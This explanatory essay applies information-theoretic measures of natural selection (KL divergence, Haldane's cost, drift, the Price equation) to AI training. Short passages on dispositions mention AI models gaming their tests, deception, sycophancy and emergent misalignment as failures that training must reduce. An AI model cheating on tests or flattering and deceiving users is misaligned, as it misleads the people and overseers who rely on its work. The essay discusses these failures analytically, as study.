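# Measuring selection pressure in AI training with tools from evolutionary biology

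## Natural selection, model training, and what selection pressure could mean

Selection pressure is a term from evolutionary biology for how strongly a process favours some variants over others. A drought puts selection pressure on plants if those with deep roots leave more seed. AI developers and researchers have borrowed the term to describe how training pushes a model towards behaviours such as being helpful or cheating on its tests. Biologists can measure selection, partly in units of information. Their measures are worth applying to AI only if training resembles selection in the respects the measures depend on, and the two processes look quite different at first sight.

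### Natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Some kinds survive and reproduce better than others (differential reproduction). Parents who contribute many descendants tend to have offspring who do too (heredity). Lewontin argued that a population will change as long as all three hold. He also noted that the principles are general because they do not specify a mechanism of inheritance. Critics have found counterexamples, and those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* include populations that meet the conditions but do not evolve, because selection keeps several variants in stable proportions.

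In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people. They looked for evidence of natural selection in alleles (alternative forms of a gene) whose frequency kept moving in one direction. One allele of the immune gene HLA-DQB1 rose from roughly 0% to roughly 20% in the past 4,000 years. Its selection coefficient, the difference in relative fitness between it and the alternative, was 4.4%. Fitness here means the factor by which one generation multiplies a type's share of the population, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%.

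Suppose the allele has a fitness of 1.044 and its rivals have a fitness of 1, ignoring the complications of sexual reproduction. An allele that starts at 10% then rises to 10.39% after one generation (10.44 parts against 90). Over 4,000 years, or about 140 human generations, the same advantage multiplies the ratio of the allele to its rivals by about 400, enough to take it from under one copy in a thousand to one in five.

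People who carry two copies of the allele have a 19-fold higher susceptibility to coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity. Akbari and colleagues attribute the allele's rise to pathogens, so the coeliac risk seems to have spread as a side effect.

### Training a language model

A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output was on a given example. Calculus shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. The list of these rates is the gradient. A gradient step changes all the weights at once, by a small amount, in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient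 descent repeats this step many times over many examples.

Most of the examples come in pretraining, when the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text.

The basic unit of reinforcement learning is the episode, one complete attempt at a task, and the only feedback is a score called the reward. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program might read some files, change a dozen lines, run the program and declare the job finished. An automatic test then returns a reward of 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights so that the actions in well-rewarded episodes become more probable. Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and AI, describes this as reinforcing the sequences of actions that earned reward in the past. She adds that developers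 often penalise the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. They usually measure that drift with KL divergence, which biologists can also use to measure how far a population has changed.

### Bits and KL divergence

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among eight takes three bits. Formulas that use natural logarithms give nats instead; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The pretraining loss is also an amount of information. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is 3 bits. The loss falls to 2 bits if a later version gives that token a probability of one in four.

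KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With $p_i$ as the share of type $i$ before and $q_i$ as its share after, it is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

This measure is the logarithm of the factor by which each type's share has changed, averaged over the new population. For example, if a population has eight equally common types and only four reproduce, each surviving type goes from one eighth of the population to one quarter. Its share has doubled, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the population has moved by one bit. The answer is the same with eight hundred types and four hundred survivors. If only a quarter of the types reproduce, the population moves by two bits.

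Real selection is usually far weaker than that. The HLA-DQB1 allele's rise in frequency from 10% to 10.39% comes to about 0.00012 bits, and selection on that allele was unusually strong. Outside the HLA region, the median selection coefficient among the signals Akbari and colleagues detected was 0.86%.

*Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post by Fruit of Preterition from the MATS research programme, describes selection as a single operation that reweights types by fitness and then renormalises. This is also Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with the old population as the prior belief. The operation doesn't require genes or organisms, which is part of why people hope to find it in training.

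### Three questions in one phrase

The strength of selection pressure can mean how fast the distribution is moving, how much total change has built up, or how tightly selection holds a particular trait in place. In both biology and AI, one of these can be high while another is low.

Speed is the divergence per generation, or per training step. It depends on both the size of a variant's advantage and how much variation there is. Thompson (2026), in *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*, cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's estimate of 0.332 for selection in favour of the dark form of the peppered moth, compared with 0.0125 to 0.0218 for the spittlebug. Even with an advantage as large as 33%, when one moth in a million is dark, a generation of selection barely changes the population, because nearly all the moths are alike.

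Total change is how far the population has ended up from where it began. An allele that starts at one copy in 1,024 and takes over completely has moved the population by 10 bits, whether it took fifty generations or fifty thousand. Change can also be fast while the total stays small. Thompson reports that selection later turned against the dark moths, with a mean coefficient of 0.113 across 26 British sites. If an allele spreads and then declines until the population returns to its old mixture, the net divergence is zero, even though the population changed a lot along the way. Training can likewise change a model back and forth with little net change.

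Tightness is a different sort of quantity because it applies to one trait at a time. Many traits have a best value, and selection removes individuals that deviate from it in either direction. Human birth weight is the textbook example. Even quite severe selection of this kind may leave the average unchanged for thousands of generations while limiting the spread around it. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection 3. Levels and transmission*, describes that spread as a balance between the fluctuations that arise when a trait is passed on and the selection that removes them. In one standard model, which Fruit of Preterition takes from the biologist Russell Lande, making the penalty for deviation four times as steep halves the trait's genetic variance, though the exact relation depends on the size of single mutations' effects.

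The total number of bits also doesn't show how tightly selection has constrained each trait. If the eight equally common types from earlier are all the combinations of fast or slow, red or blue, and large or small, and only the fast ones reproduce, the population moves by one bit. Speed is then completely fixed, while colour is still evenly split. In another population of eight equally common types, every fast animal is red and every slow one is blue. The same selection again moves the population by one bit, but now no blue animals are left, even though colour did not affect which animals reproduced.

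Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, measured selection trait by trait using Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They could record every individual in every generation, which is practically impossible with living populations. They found strong selection on the amount of information a program's code held about its environment, weak selection on the length of the code, and no selection on a neutral marker built so that it could not affect reproduction.

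For AI, people usually want to know about tightness. Developers score behaviour, such as whether a program passed a test or which answer a human rater preferred. But training produces a model with dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training, and nobody scores those directly. A model that learned to repair programs may have become careful about whether code works, or it may have become good at satisfying whatever the test checks. If both tendencies earn the same reward on every training task, a million episodes can change the model a lot and still leave open which of the two it has.

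Many examples support this worry. Anthropic lists deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the common failures that training after pretraining has to reduce. A 2026 LessWrong post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, discusses emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The post broadly endorses the comparison between training and selective breeding, but treats emergent misalignment as a strange property of gradient descent that has to be studied directly.

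The two characters in *The Standard Analogy* also argue, in effect, about tightness. Simplicia argues that evolution selected only for number of descendants, which left human motives loosely constrained, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want, and "dense supervision tightly constrains the solutions that are found". Her opponent Doomimir replies that if a good future requires 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, which is one possibility in about 10³⁰, then training a model into humanlike behaviour might supply a few of those bits. The figure of 100 is a supposition that nobody has measured. Simplicia's argument is strong for inputs that resemble the training examples, but weaker for a disposition that appears only in situations the examples didn't cover, which are the situations Doomimir has in mind.

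### Is training a kind of selection?

One answer is that training is selection, so the same mathematics applies to it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, an identity that biologists use to split the change in an average trait into parts. From it he derives a general form for any update, which combines a force towards better performance, a metric that rescales the force in each direction, a bias such as momentum, and noise. Natural selection fits this form, as do gradient descent and Adam, a widely used refinement of it. Frank holds that the law still applies when the population shrinks to a single set of weights. He acknowledges that the law is a notation for dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis.

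That concession bothers Grimmer (2026), who calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative" in *Direct From Darwin*. One can sort the parts of any optimiser into Frank's categories without learning whether an evolving population could have produced its behaviour. Grimmer therefore starts from a model of an asexual population and proves that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a sample of the data at each step, faithfully simulates Darwinian evolution once one adds random drift of a specific form. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. These results establish much more than a shared notation. However, ordinary training runs lack the added drift, so they are not quite evolution even by Grimmer's standard.

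The other answer is that the likeness is only verbal. The most fundamental argument for this rests on a distinction that Levins and Lewontin (1983) drew in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* between two ways a system can change. In transformational change, every individual goes through the same life history, as stars do from main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. In variational change, which Darwin's theory describes, the individuals need not change, and the population changes because the proportions of different types shift. As far as they knew, only living things evolved this way. A network in training looks much more like a star, or like Lamarck's giraffe stretching its own neck, because training repeatedly alters one set of weights instead of changing the proportions of competing sets. Gradient steps are also directed at reducing the loss, whereas mutations arise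 regardless of whether they would help.

Genetic algorithms literally select networks. As Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe them, these algorithms score a population of networks, keep the best and add random noise to their weights to make the next generation. They can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent. Only selection improves the networks in a genetic algorithm, whereas an ordinary training run relies on gradient steps.

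Defending the first answer against Levins and Lewontin requires identifying a population. One candidate is inside the network. Ding, Guo and colleagues suggest in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that a network starts with many possible solutions to its task, which compete for limited resources until the fittest prevail. Another candidate is the set of outputs a model might produce in reinforcement learning. Each output's probability can be treated as its share of the population, and reward raises some shares while lowering others. The defence is easier because philosophers use "natural selection" in two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The capacious sense includes the full cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction. The focused sense covers only the sorting step, so a process could qualify without anything like parents and offspring.

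Some of the biologists' tools apply whether or not training counts as natural selection. KL divergence compares any two probability distributions over the same set of possibilities, so even someone who doubts that training is a form of selection can use it to measure how far and how fast a model's outputs have moved. Other results depend on further assumptions, such as those on how small an advantage selection can favour despite chance, or how much selection on one trait changes another. Biologists derived these results for populations with heredity and drift, and anyone who applies them to a training run needs a separate argument for each.

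## How biologists measure the information gained by selection

### The gain from one generation

The simplest model of selection tracks only the shares of different types in a population. If type $i$ has share $p_i$ and fitness $w_i$, and the average fitness is $\bar w=\sum_i p_i w_i$, then its share in the next generation is

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,w_i}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose 20% of the plants in a field have deep roots. In a dry year, each of them leaves three seedlings, while each shallow-rooted plant leaves one. The average fitness is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the share of deep-rooted plants rises to 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Bayes' theorem uses the same arithmetic, with the probability of the evidence in place of fitness. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 20% chance, and sees evidence three times as probable if the hypothesis is true, should now give it a 43% chance. Fruit of Preterition adds that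 the formula fails for organisms that reproduce sexually, because recombination (the shuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring) produces combinations that neither parent had.

The formula makes the KL divergence from the old population to the new one easy to calculate. Each share has changed by the factor $w_i/\bar w$, so

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{w_i}{\bar w}=\mathbb{E}_q[\ln w]-\ln\bar w,$$

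where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over the new population. For the plants this is 0.43 × ln 3 − ln 1.4, which is about 0.13 nats or 0.19 bits.

When fitnesses differ only slightly, the expression becomes simpler still. Write each fitness as $w_i=\bar w(1+x_i)$, where the small numbers $x_i$ average zero over the old population. Then $q_i=p_i(1+x_i)$, and $\ln(1+x_i)$ is close to $x_i-x_i^2/2$. Multiplying out and dropping the cubes leaves

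$$D(q\,\|\,p)\approx\sum_i p_i\left(x_i+\tfrac12x_i^2\right)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(x)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ln w).$$

The information gained from a round of weak selection is half the variance of log fitness. For an allele at frequency $p$ with a small advantage $s$, this is $\tfrac12 s^2p(1-p)$, so halving the advantage cuts the gain to a quarter.

Because of that square, the gains of successive generations do not add up to the total change. An allele with a 1% advantage that spreads from one copy in a thousand to every copy changes the population by 6.9 nats. But each generation raises the allele's frequency by about $sp(1-p)$ and gains $s/2$ nats per unit of increase, so the gains sum to only about 0.005 nats. KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. If someone walks a hundred metres in a hundred equal steps, the squares of the steps add up to one hundredth of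 the square of the total distance.

### Fisher's theorem

The variance of fitness also appears in the best-known theorem about natural selection, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In the simple model, if every type keeps its fitness, the next generation's average fitness is $\sum_i q_iw_i=\sum_i p_iw_i^2/\bar w$, which exceeds the old average by $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\bar w$. The proportional increase in average fitness is therefore the variance of relative fitness. Under weak selection, this is about twice the KL gain. The plants' average fitness would rise from 1.4 to about 1.86 if the drought continued.

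Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant, and the environment includes the other members of the population. Fisher did not claim that selection always makes populations fitter, though many readers have taken the theorem to mean this. In a forest where taller trees shade their neighbours, for example, tall trees leave more seeds than short ones, so they spread. Once all the trees are tall, none gets more light than the others, and each has put resources into its trunk that could have gone into seeds. The forest ends up producing fewer seeds, even though fitness varied and selection acted throughout. For sexual species, the theorem also counts only the part of the variance that parents pass on reliably.

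*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* avoids the misreading by restating the theorem so that the variance of fitness sets the rate at which information is updated, whether or not average fitness goes up. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, also interprets Fisher's variance as information that a population accumulates, though he concedes that earlier attempts to connect selection with information theory had never been compelling. On this reading, a high rate of gain means that the mixture of types is changing quickly, but the change may not be an improvement.

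### The cost of replacing one allele with another

Selection works through some individuals dying or failing to breed. In a 1957 paper included in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), Haldane asked how many must do so for one allele to replace another. He imagined a sudden change in the environment, such as smoke pollution or a new predator, that makes a rare and previously harmful allele useful. Until that allele has spread, the population's average fitness is lower than it would be if everyone carried it, and the fractional shortfall is called the genetic load.

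If carriers have fitness $1+s$ and others have fitness 1, the load is about $s(1-p)$ when the allele has frequency $p$. The frequency meanwhile rises by about $sp(1-p)$ per generation. Adding up the load from the starting frequency $p_0$ until the allele has taken over gives

$$\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{s(1-p)}{s\,p(1-p)}\,dp=\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p}=-\ln p_0.$$

The advantage $s$ cancels out of the total because an allele with half the advantage causes half as many selective deaths per generation but takes twice as many generations to spread. Only the allele's initial rarity affects the total. For an allele that starts at one copy in a thousand, the total is ln 1000, which is 6.9 nats or about 10 bits. In a population that stays at 10,000 individuals, that means roughly 69,000 selective deaths in total.

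The sum is the same as the information gained because of how the favoured allele spreads. In each generation its share grows by the factor $(1+s)/\bar w$, which is $1/(1-L)$ if $L$ is that generation's load. Multiplied together, these factors take the share from $p_0$ to 1, so their logarithms add up to $-\ln p_0$. The sum of logarithms equals the information gained for selection of any strength, but Haldane's count of deaths matches it only when selection is weak. If every individual without the allele dies in the first generation, the count is just under one population's worth.

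In diploids (organisms with two copies of each gene), the number of deaths needed for selection to replace one allele with another depends on dominance. Haldane calculated that an allele that starts at one copy in 20,000 requires 9.9 populations' worth of deaths if it is dominant and about 79 if it is nearly recessive. A fully recessive allele that starts at 1% requires about 105. He took 30 as typical. If selection reduces a species' fitness by about a tenth, which he considered plausible, it can complete one replacement every 300 generations. Two species that differ at 1,000 loci (positions in the genome) would then need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane thought this fitted the fossil record, but expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

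The mathematician William Feller argued that the true cost may be much lower because Haldane neglected the effect of selection on population size, as Kimura and Crow report in *Natural selection and gene substitution*. Haldane's figure of one tenth for how much selection a species can bear was also a guess. His estimate of 300 generations depends directly on that guess, but the formula $-\ln p_0$ does not.

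### Speed limits, with and without sex

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used the cost of selection to calculate how fast genetic information accumulates. He defined this information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the load. His estimate of 0.199 for the load gives a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, higher animals would have accumulated roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian began 500 million years ago.

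Kimura's rule sets a minimum loss of fitness for each bit of information gained. Evolving populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, with mutations in a gene for the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, have violated this rule, which assumes that a population gradually catches up with a fixed environment. A more robust way to measure the lost fitness uses regret, a concept from computational learning theory. Here, regret is how much less the population has grown, on a log scale, than its most successful lineage. The population includes that lineage, so it can never be smaller than it. In a clonal population with no new mutations, regret therefore cannot exceed $-\ln p_0$, where $p_0$ is the lineage's initial share, however the environment changes. Haldane's quantity is thus an upper limit on regret rather than a fixed amount.

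Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. If each mating pair has $N$ offspring on average, a species gains less than about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation in the long run, because only two of the $N$ can survive in a stable population. If $N$ is 16, for example, selection keeps one in eight, which gives 3 bits. Worden counts only information that shows up in observable traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown, and halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. The limit covers all traits together, so the brain can gain only part of the total.

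Worden's limit reached discussions of AI through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's argument includes the 3-bit figure, with a caution that it seems to disagree with a computer simulation and that Worden may have imposed extra conditions.

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. His model gives each individual a genome of $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to roughly one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but it can gain on the order of $\sqrt G$ bits if parents recombine their genomes. Random genomes differ in their number of good positions by roughly $\sqrt G$, and removing the worse half raises the average by a sizeable fraction of that spread. Without recombination,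 the survivors soon become too alike for this to continue, but reshuffling their genomes restores most of the spread. For a genome with 100 million bits, which is Worden's figure for humans, MacKay's rate would be around 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden considers MacKay's model absurd as biology. He objects that counting "fit" positions does not measure the information in the organism, and that fitness does not add up position by position. For example, in the Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions that cells use to release energy, every enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product than a sum.

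Neither objection is decisive. Under a stricter definition of information, the average gain per generation is still of order $\sqrt G$, because a population that improves by about $\sqrt G$ positions per generation perfects all $G$ in about $\sqrt G$ generations. Replacing the sum with a product also changes little if each bad position reduces fitness by some percentage, because the same individuals would still make up the better half. MacKay's result may fail under epistasis, where a position is good or bad depending on what is at other positions. Worden's examples, the eye and the brain, involve epistasis because many parts have to fit together.

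In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) discuss a model that shows how much epistasis can limit adaptation. A population starts with one random genome and accepts single beneficial mutations until none is left. Without epistasis, it reaches the best possible genome after changing about 75% of the positions. With maximum epistasis, it gets stuck on a minor peak after about $\ln(3L-1)$ changes, where $L$ is the number of positions. For a bacterium with 5 million positions, that is about 17 changes, and the rest of the genome is as random as at the start.

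This result undermines a popular shortcut, counting the positions where selection removes mutations and assigning each two bits, enough to choose among DNA's four letters. Any single change would lower fitness in the stuck population, so the shortcut gives 10 million bits. But about one genome in 15 million is such a peak, and narrowing the possibilities that far takes only about 24 bits. Selection may therefore be holding every position in place even though it chose almost none of them. Peck and Waxman propose a different measure, reproductive information, which is roughly how much the theory of natural selection reduces one's uncertainty about an organism's characteristics when one already knows which types are fit.

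### Chance in a finite population

Chance also changes a type's share, which the description so far has left out. Some carriers die in accidents and others have unusually many offspring, so a type with higher fitness does not always increase its share. The standard Wright–Fisher model represents this by drawing the type of each member of the next generation at random, with probabilities equal to the shares expected after selection. If an allele's expected frequency is $q$, its actual frequency after $N_e$ draws has variance $q(1-q)/N_e$. This random change is called genetic drift, and $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. Random sampling of training data adds comparable noise to gradient descent.

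In a population with an effective size ($N_e$) of 100, selection raises the frequency of an allele at 50% with a 1% advantage by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation, while drift typically moves it by five points. Because selection acts in the same direction every generation, its total effect grows in proportion to $t$, the number of generations. Drift changes direction at random, so its typical total effect grows only as $\sqrt t$, and selection would catch up after about 400 generations. But drift usually eliminates one allele or the other before then, within a number of generations comparable to $N_e$, here about 100.

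The same reasoning gives a general threshold. The ratio of selection to drift in one generation is of order $s\sqrt{N_e}$. Selection acts over about $N_e$ generations, which improves the ratio by another factor of $\sqrt{N_e}$ and makes it $N_es$. The allele's fate is a matter of chance when $N_es$ is much less than 1, and selection strongly influences it when $N_es$ is much more than 1. The change between the two is gradual. In a clonal population of 100, for example, a single new copy with no advantage has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. By Kimura's standard formula, that chance rises to 1.1% for an advantage of 0.1%, to 2.3% for an advantage of 1%, and to 18% for an advantage of 10%. Even a very useful new allele usually disappears, because it starts out so rare.

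Fruit of Preterition treats drift as the noise on a communication channel, with selection sending the signal. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably. For one locus it is roughly

$$\tfrac12\ln\bigl(1+N_e\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln w)\bigr)$$

nats per generation. An allele at 50% with a 1% advantage, in a population of 10,000, has a capacity of about 0.16 bits. The formula treats drift as bell-shaped noise of constant size. Drift actually depends on the allele's frequency, and the approximation breaks down when the allele is nearly absent or nearly universal.

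Fruit of Preterition combines this capacity with Haldane's estimate of the selective deaths each replacement requires, and concludes that selection can act on only a small fraction of loci at once, so most genetic variation has to be neutral. Kimura argued similarly in 1968 that mammals were replacing genetic variants too fast for selection to have driven every replacement. The conclusion depends on all the loci in a genome having to share the capacity of one locus, and work on many loci at once suggests that they don't.

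### Comparing a population with its neutral twin

Drift also causes a problem for measurement. A population that has drifted a long way shows a large KL divergence from its ancestors, even if selection had nothing to do with it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, solve this by changing the comparison. Imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times with selection, and many times with selection switched off but with the same mutation and drift. Let $\psi(u)$ be how often some outcome $u$ occurs with selection, and $\varphi(u)$ how often it occurs without. The information that selection has accumulated is

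$$D(U)=\sum_u \psi(u)\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}.$$

It is zero if selection makes no difference to the outcomes, however far the population has wandered.

The amount depends on what one counts as the outcome. Hledík and colleagues define it for the state of the whole population, meaning the frequencies of all its genotypes ($X$), for the genotype of one individual drawn at random ($G$), and for that individual's phenotype, its observable traits ($Z$). The three quantities always stand in the order

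$$D(X)\ge D(G)\ge D(Z).$$

The proof is short. Consider the population and the random individual together. KL divergence obeys a chain rule, which allows one to split the joint divergence in either order:

$$D(X)+D(G|X)=D(G)+D(X|G).$$

Here $D(G|X)$ is the information selection adds to an individual's genotype once the population's state is known. It is zero because drawing an individual from a known population works the same way whatever produced the population. $D(X|G)$ cannot be negative, so $D(X)$ is at least $D(G)$. The same argument applies to genotype and phenotype, because selection changes how common a genotype is but not which traits develop from it.

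The measured information can fall at either step, from populations to genotypes or from genotypes to traits. Suppose that without selection, half of the repeated populations end up with only allele A and half with only allele B, while selection for diversity keeps every population at an even mixture. A random individual has a 50% chance of carrying A either way, so $D(G)$ is zero, but $D(X)$ is large because the populations themselves are completely different. Different genotypes can also produce overlapping ranges of a trait, as when two alleles shift average height by less than the variation that diet causes. The trait then carries less information about selection than the genes do.

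The order is useful in practice because the quantity calculated for a single trait is a minimum for the other two. Biologists can often tabulate how often each value of a trait would arise, which nobody can do for every possible genome. The trait need not be the one under selection, since selection also shifts traits that are correlated with its target. Biologists record such correlations in a table called the G-matrix.

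### Why weak selection is efficient

Hledík and colleagues then prove a limit on how fast information can accumulate. In one generation,

$$\Delta D(X)\le kN\langle C\rangle .$$

$N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents. $C$ is the cost of selection, the variation in fitness that the population must show for selection to act, and the angle brackets denote its average over the repeated runs. $C$ equals $\sum_g x_g\hat w_g\log_2\hat w_g$, where $x_g$ is the frequency of genotype $g$ and $\hat w_g$ is its fitness divided by the average. This is the KL gain from the beginning of this section, in bits, so under weak selection it is also about half the variance of fitness, converted from nats to bits. It differs from Haldane's cost, which added up the load over a whole replacement.

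The factor $kN$ comes from the $kN$ separate choices of a parent made during reproduction. Selection biases each choice by $C$ bits relative to a random one. Selection acts only through these choices, so the population cannot gain more than $kNC$ bits of information in that generation.

The population can gain much less. Suppose one of 100 asexual individuals carries a useful allele, and selection is so strong that only the carrier reproduces. Each of the 100 offspring must then have that parent, which would have had a one in 100 chance of being chosen without selection. Each choice of parent therefore takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, of selection, and all 100 choices take 664 bits. But learning which allele took over provides only 6.6 bits, because every choice identifies the same parent. The population has kept one bit for each bit of $C$.

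At the other extreme, an advantage can be so slight that it barely improves the allele's chance of taking over. The allele spreads or disappears along much the same random paths as it would without selection. Almost all of selection's effect is on whether the allele takes over, and hardly any is on the speed or smoothness of its path. The information gained per unit of cost is then close to its limit of $N$ bits. Each such allele contributes very little, so selection has to act on many alleles for a population to gain a lot this way.

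This difference explains much of the disagreement over speed limits. Kimura and Worden ignored drift, and without drift, information can't accumulate faster than the cost of selection, $C$. Hledík and colleagues prove a limit that is looser by a factor of $N$, which allows MacKay's rate. When half of each generation reproduces, $C$ is one bit, so a sexual population of 10,000 could in principle gain up to 20,000 bits per generation. Real populations may come nowhere near this limit, and Worden's doubts about additive fitness still apply.

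Hledík and colleagues calculate that in a human population with an effective size of 10,000 and a modest $C$ of 0.03 bits, selection could specify the equivalent of 10% of the genome, 600 million bits, in about a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

Breeders face a related trade-off. Stronger selection produces a larger immediate response, but past some point it reduces the long-term response they can achieve, because it uses up the genetic diversity that later selection depends on.

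### Accumulating information and keeping it

Mutation keeps disturbing what selection has achieved. Eventually the two balance, and $D(X)$ stops rising, but selection still causes some individuals to leave fewer offspring in every generation. Someone who measured only the change in information would record zero and might wrongly conclude that there was no selection pressure. Fruit of Preterition argues that most selection maintains existing information against mutation in this way, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

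The price of upkeep also depends on the strength of selection. For a locus with two alleles under strong selection, a population can maintain about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits per unit of cost, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate. Population size doesn't enter, because selection removes each bad mutation soon after it appears. Under very weak selection the figure is about

$$\frac{N}{\mu(1+4N\mu)}.$$

In a population of 100 individuals with a mutation rate of one in 10,000, strong selection maintains about 6,900 bits per unit of cost, while weak selection maintains about 960,000. But weak selection maintains only a small fraction of a bit at a single locus, so its efficiency is of little use there.

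Hledík and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 loci at once in a population of 40 individuals, each with a single set of genes. Recombination was free, so offspring took each allele from either parent at random. Every beneficial allele raised fitness by 1%, which makes $Ns$ only 0.4, below the drift threshold. At the start, about half of the loci had beneficial alleles. The simulation ran for 5,000 generations to settle, then for another 200,000 to collect statistics.

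Selection maintained 88.0 bits of information about the trait, which was the number of beneficial alleles an individual carried. A random genome would be that good about as often as 88 tossed coins all land heads. Maintaining this information required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. That is about 71,000 bits maintained for each bit of selection per generation, close to the theoretical value of 74,000 for weak selection. Almost every individual locus remained uncertain, however. Each held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to carrying the better allele about 67% of the time instead of 50%.

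This result weakens the argument that most variation must be neutral because selection lacks the capacity to act on it. Selection can influence a very large number of loci using little of its capacity if it influences each only slightly. Geneticists have found that many traits depend on large numbers of loci with small effects. A researcher who tested the loci one at a time could therefore easily miss selection that was obvious in the trait.

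The efficiency depends on recombination. In further simulations with 10,000 loci, populations that recombined freely maintained about as much information under weak selection as if each locus had evolved alone. Once the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation, the loci began to interfere with one another, because a good allele can disappear when it shares a genome with bad ones. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Populations without recombination maintained less information at every cost. According to a result by the computer scientist Chris Watkins, they cannot maintain more than about $\ln(N)/\mu$ bits, however strong the selection. Nobody has yet proved a general limit on maintaining information like the one on accumulating it.

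## Whether gradient descent obeys the same equations as natural selection

### The Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Let $z$ be the value of the trait in each type, and let $w$ be the type's relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the population's average. Then

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

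The first term, a covariance, is the change due to some types gaining share in the population. It is positive when types with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the change that occurs during transmission from parent to offspring. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a type's offspring and their parents, and the term averages this difference over all offspring.

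Suppose a field contains three types of plant:

| Root depth | Share before | Seedlings per plant | Relative fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 20 cm | 25% | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 30 cm | 25% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

If seedlings grow roots as deep as their parents', the average depth rises from 17.5 cm to 22.5 cm, and the covariance equals this 5 cm increase. Now suppose the deepest-rooted plants have offspring with roots of 28 cm, 2 cm shorter than their parents'. These offspring make up half of the new population, so the second term is −1 cm and the average rises by 4 cm.

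This equation can describe a single network in training, but not usefully. There is only one set of weights, and its share is 100% before and after a training step, so the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole step. Read literally, the Price equation leads to the same conclusion as Levins and Lewontin, that a network changes by transformation and not by selection.

### Frank's law

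The law that Frank derives from the Price equation is an attempt to get past this. He begins by rewriting the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the field of plants, the variance of root depth is 68.75 cm², and the line that best fits relative fitness against depth rises by about 0.073 per centimetre. Multiplying the two gives 5 cm again. With many traits, the slope becomes a list of slopes $f$, and the variance becomes a table $M$ of variances and covariances. Frank then adds a bias $b$ for changes in transmission and a noise term $\xi$ that averages zero:

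$$\Delta\theta=Mf+b+\xi.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a population's average traits or a network's weights. The terms match up as follows, where performance is the negative of the loss.

| Term | Natural selection | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force $f$ | Slope of fitness on each trait | Gradient of performance at the current weights | The same gradient |
| Metric $M$ | Variances and covariances of the traits | One step size for every weight | Step size divided by the recent size of each weight's gradient |
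| Bias $b$ | Changes in transmission, such as mutation in one direction | None | Momentum from earlier steps |
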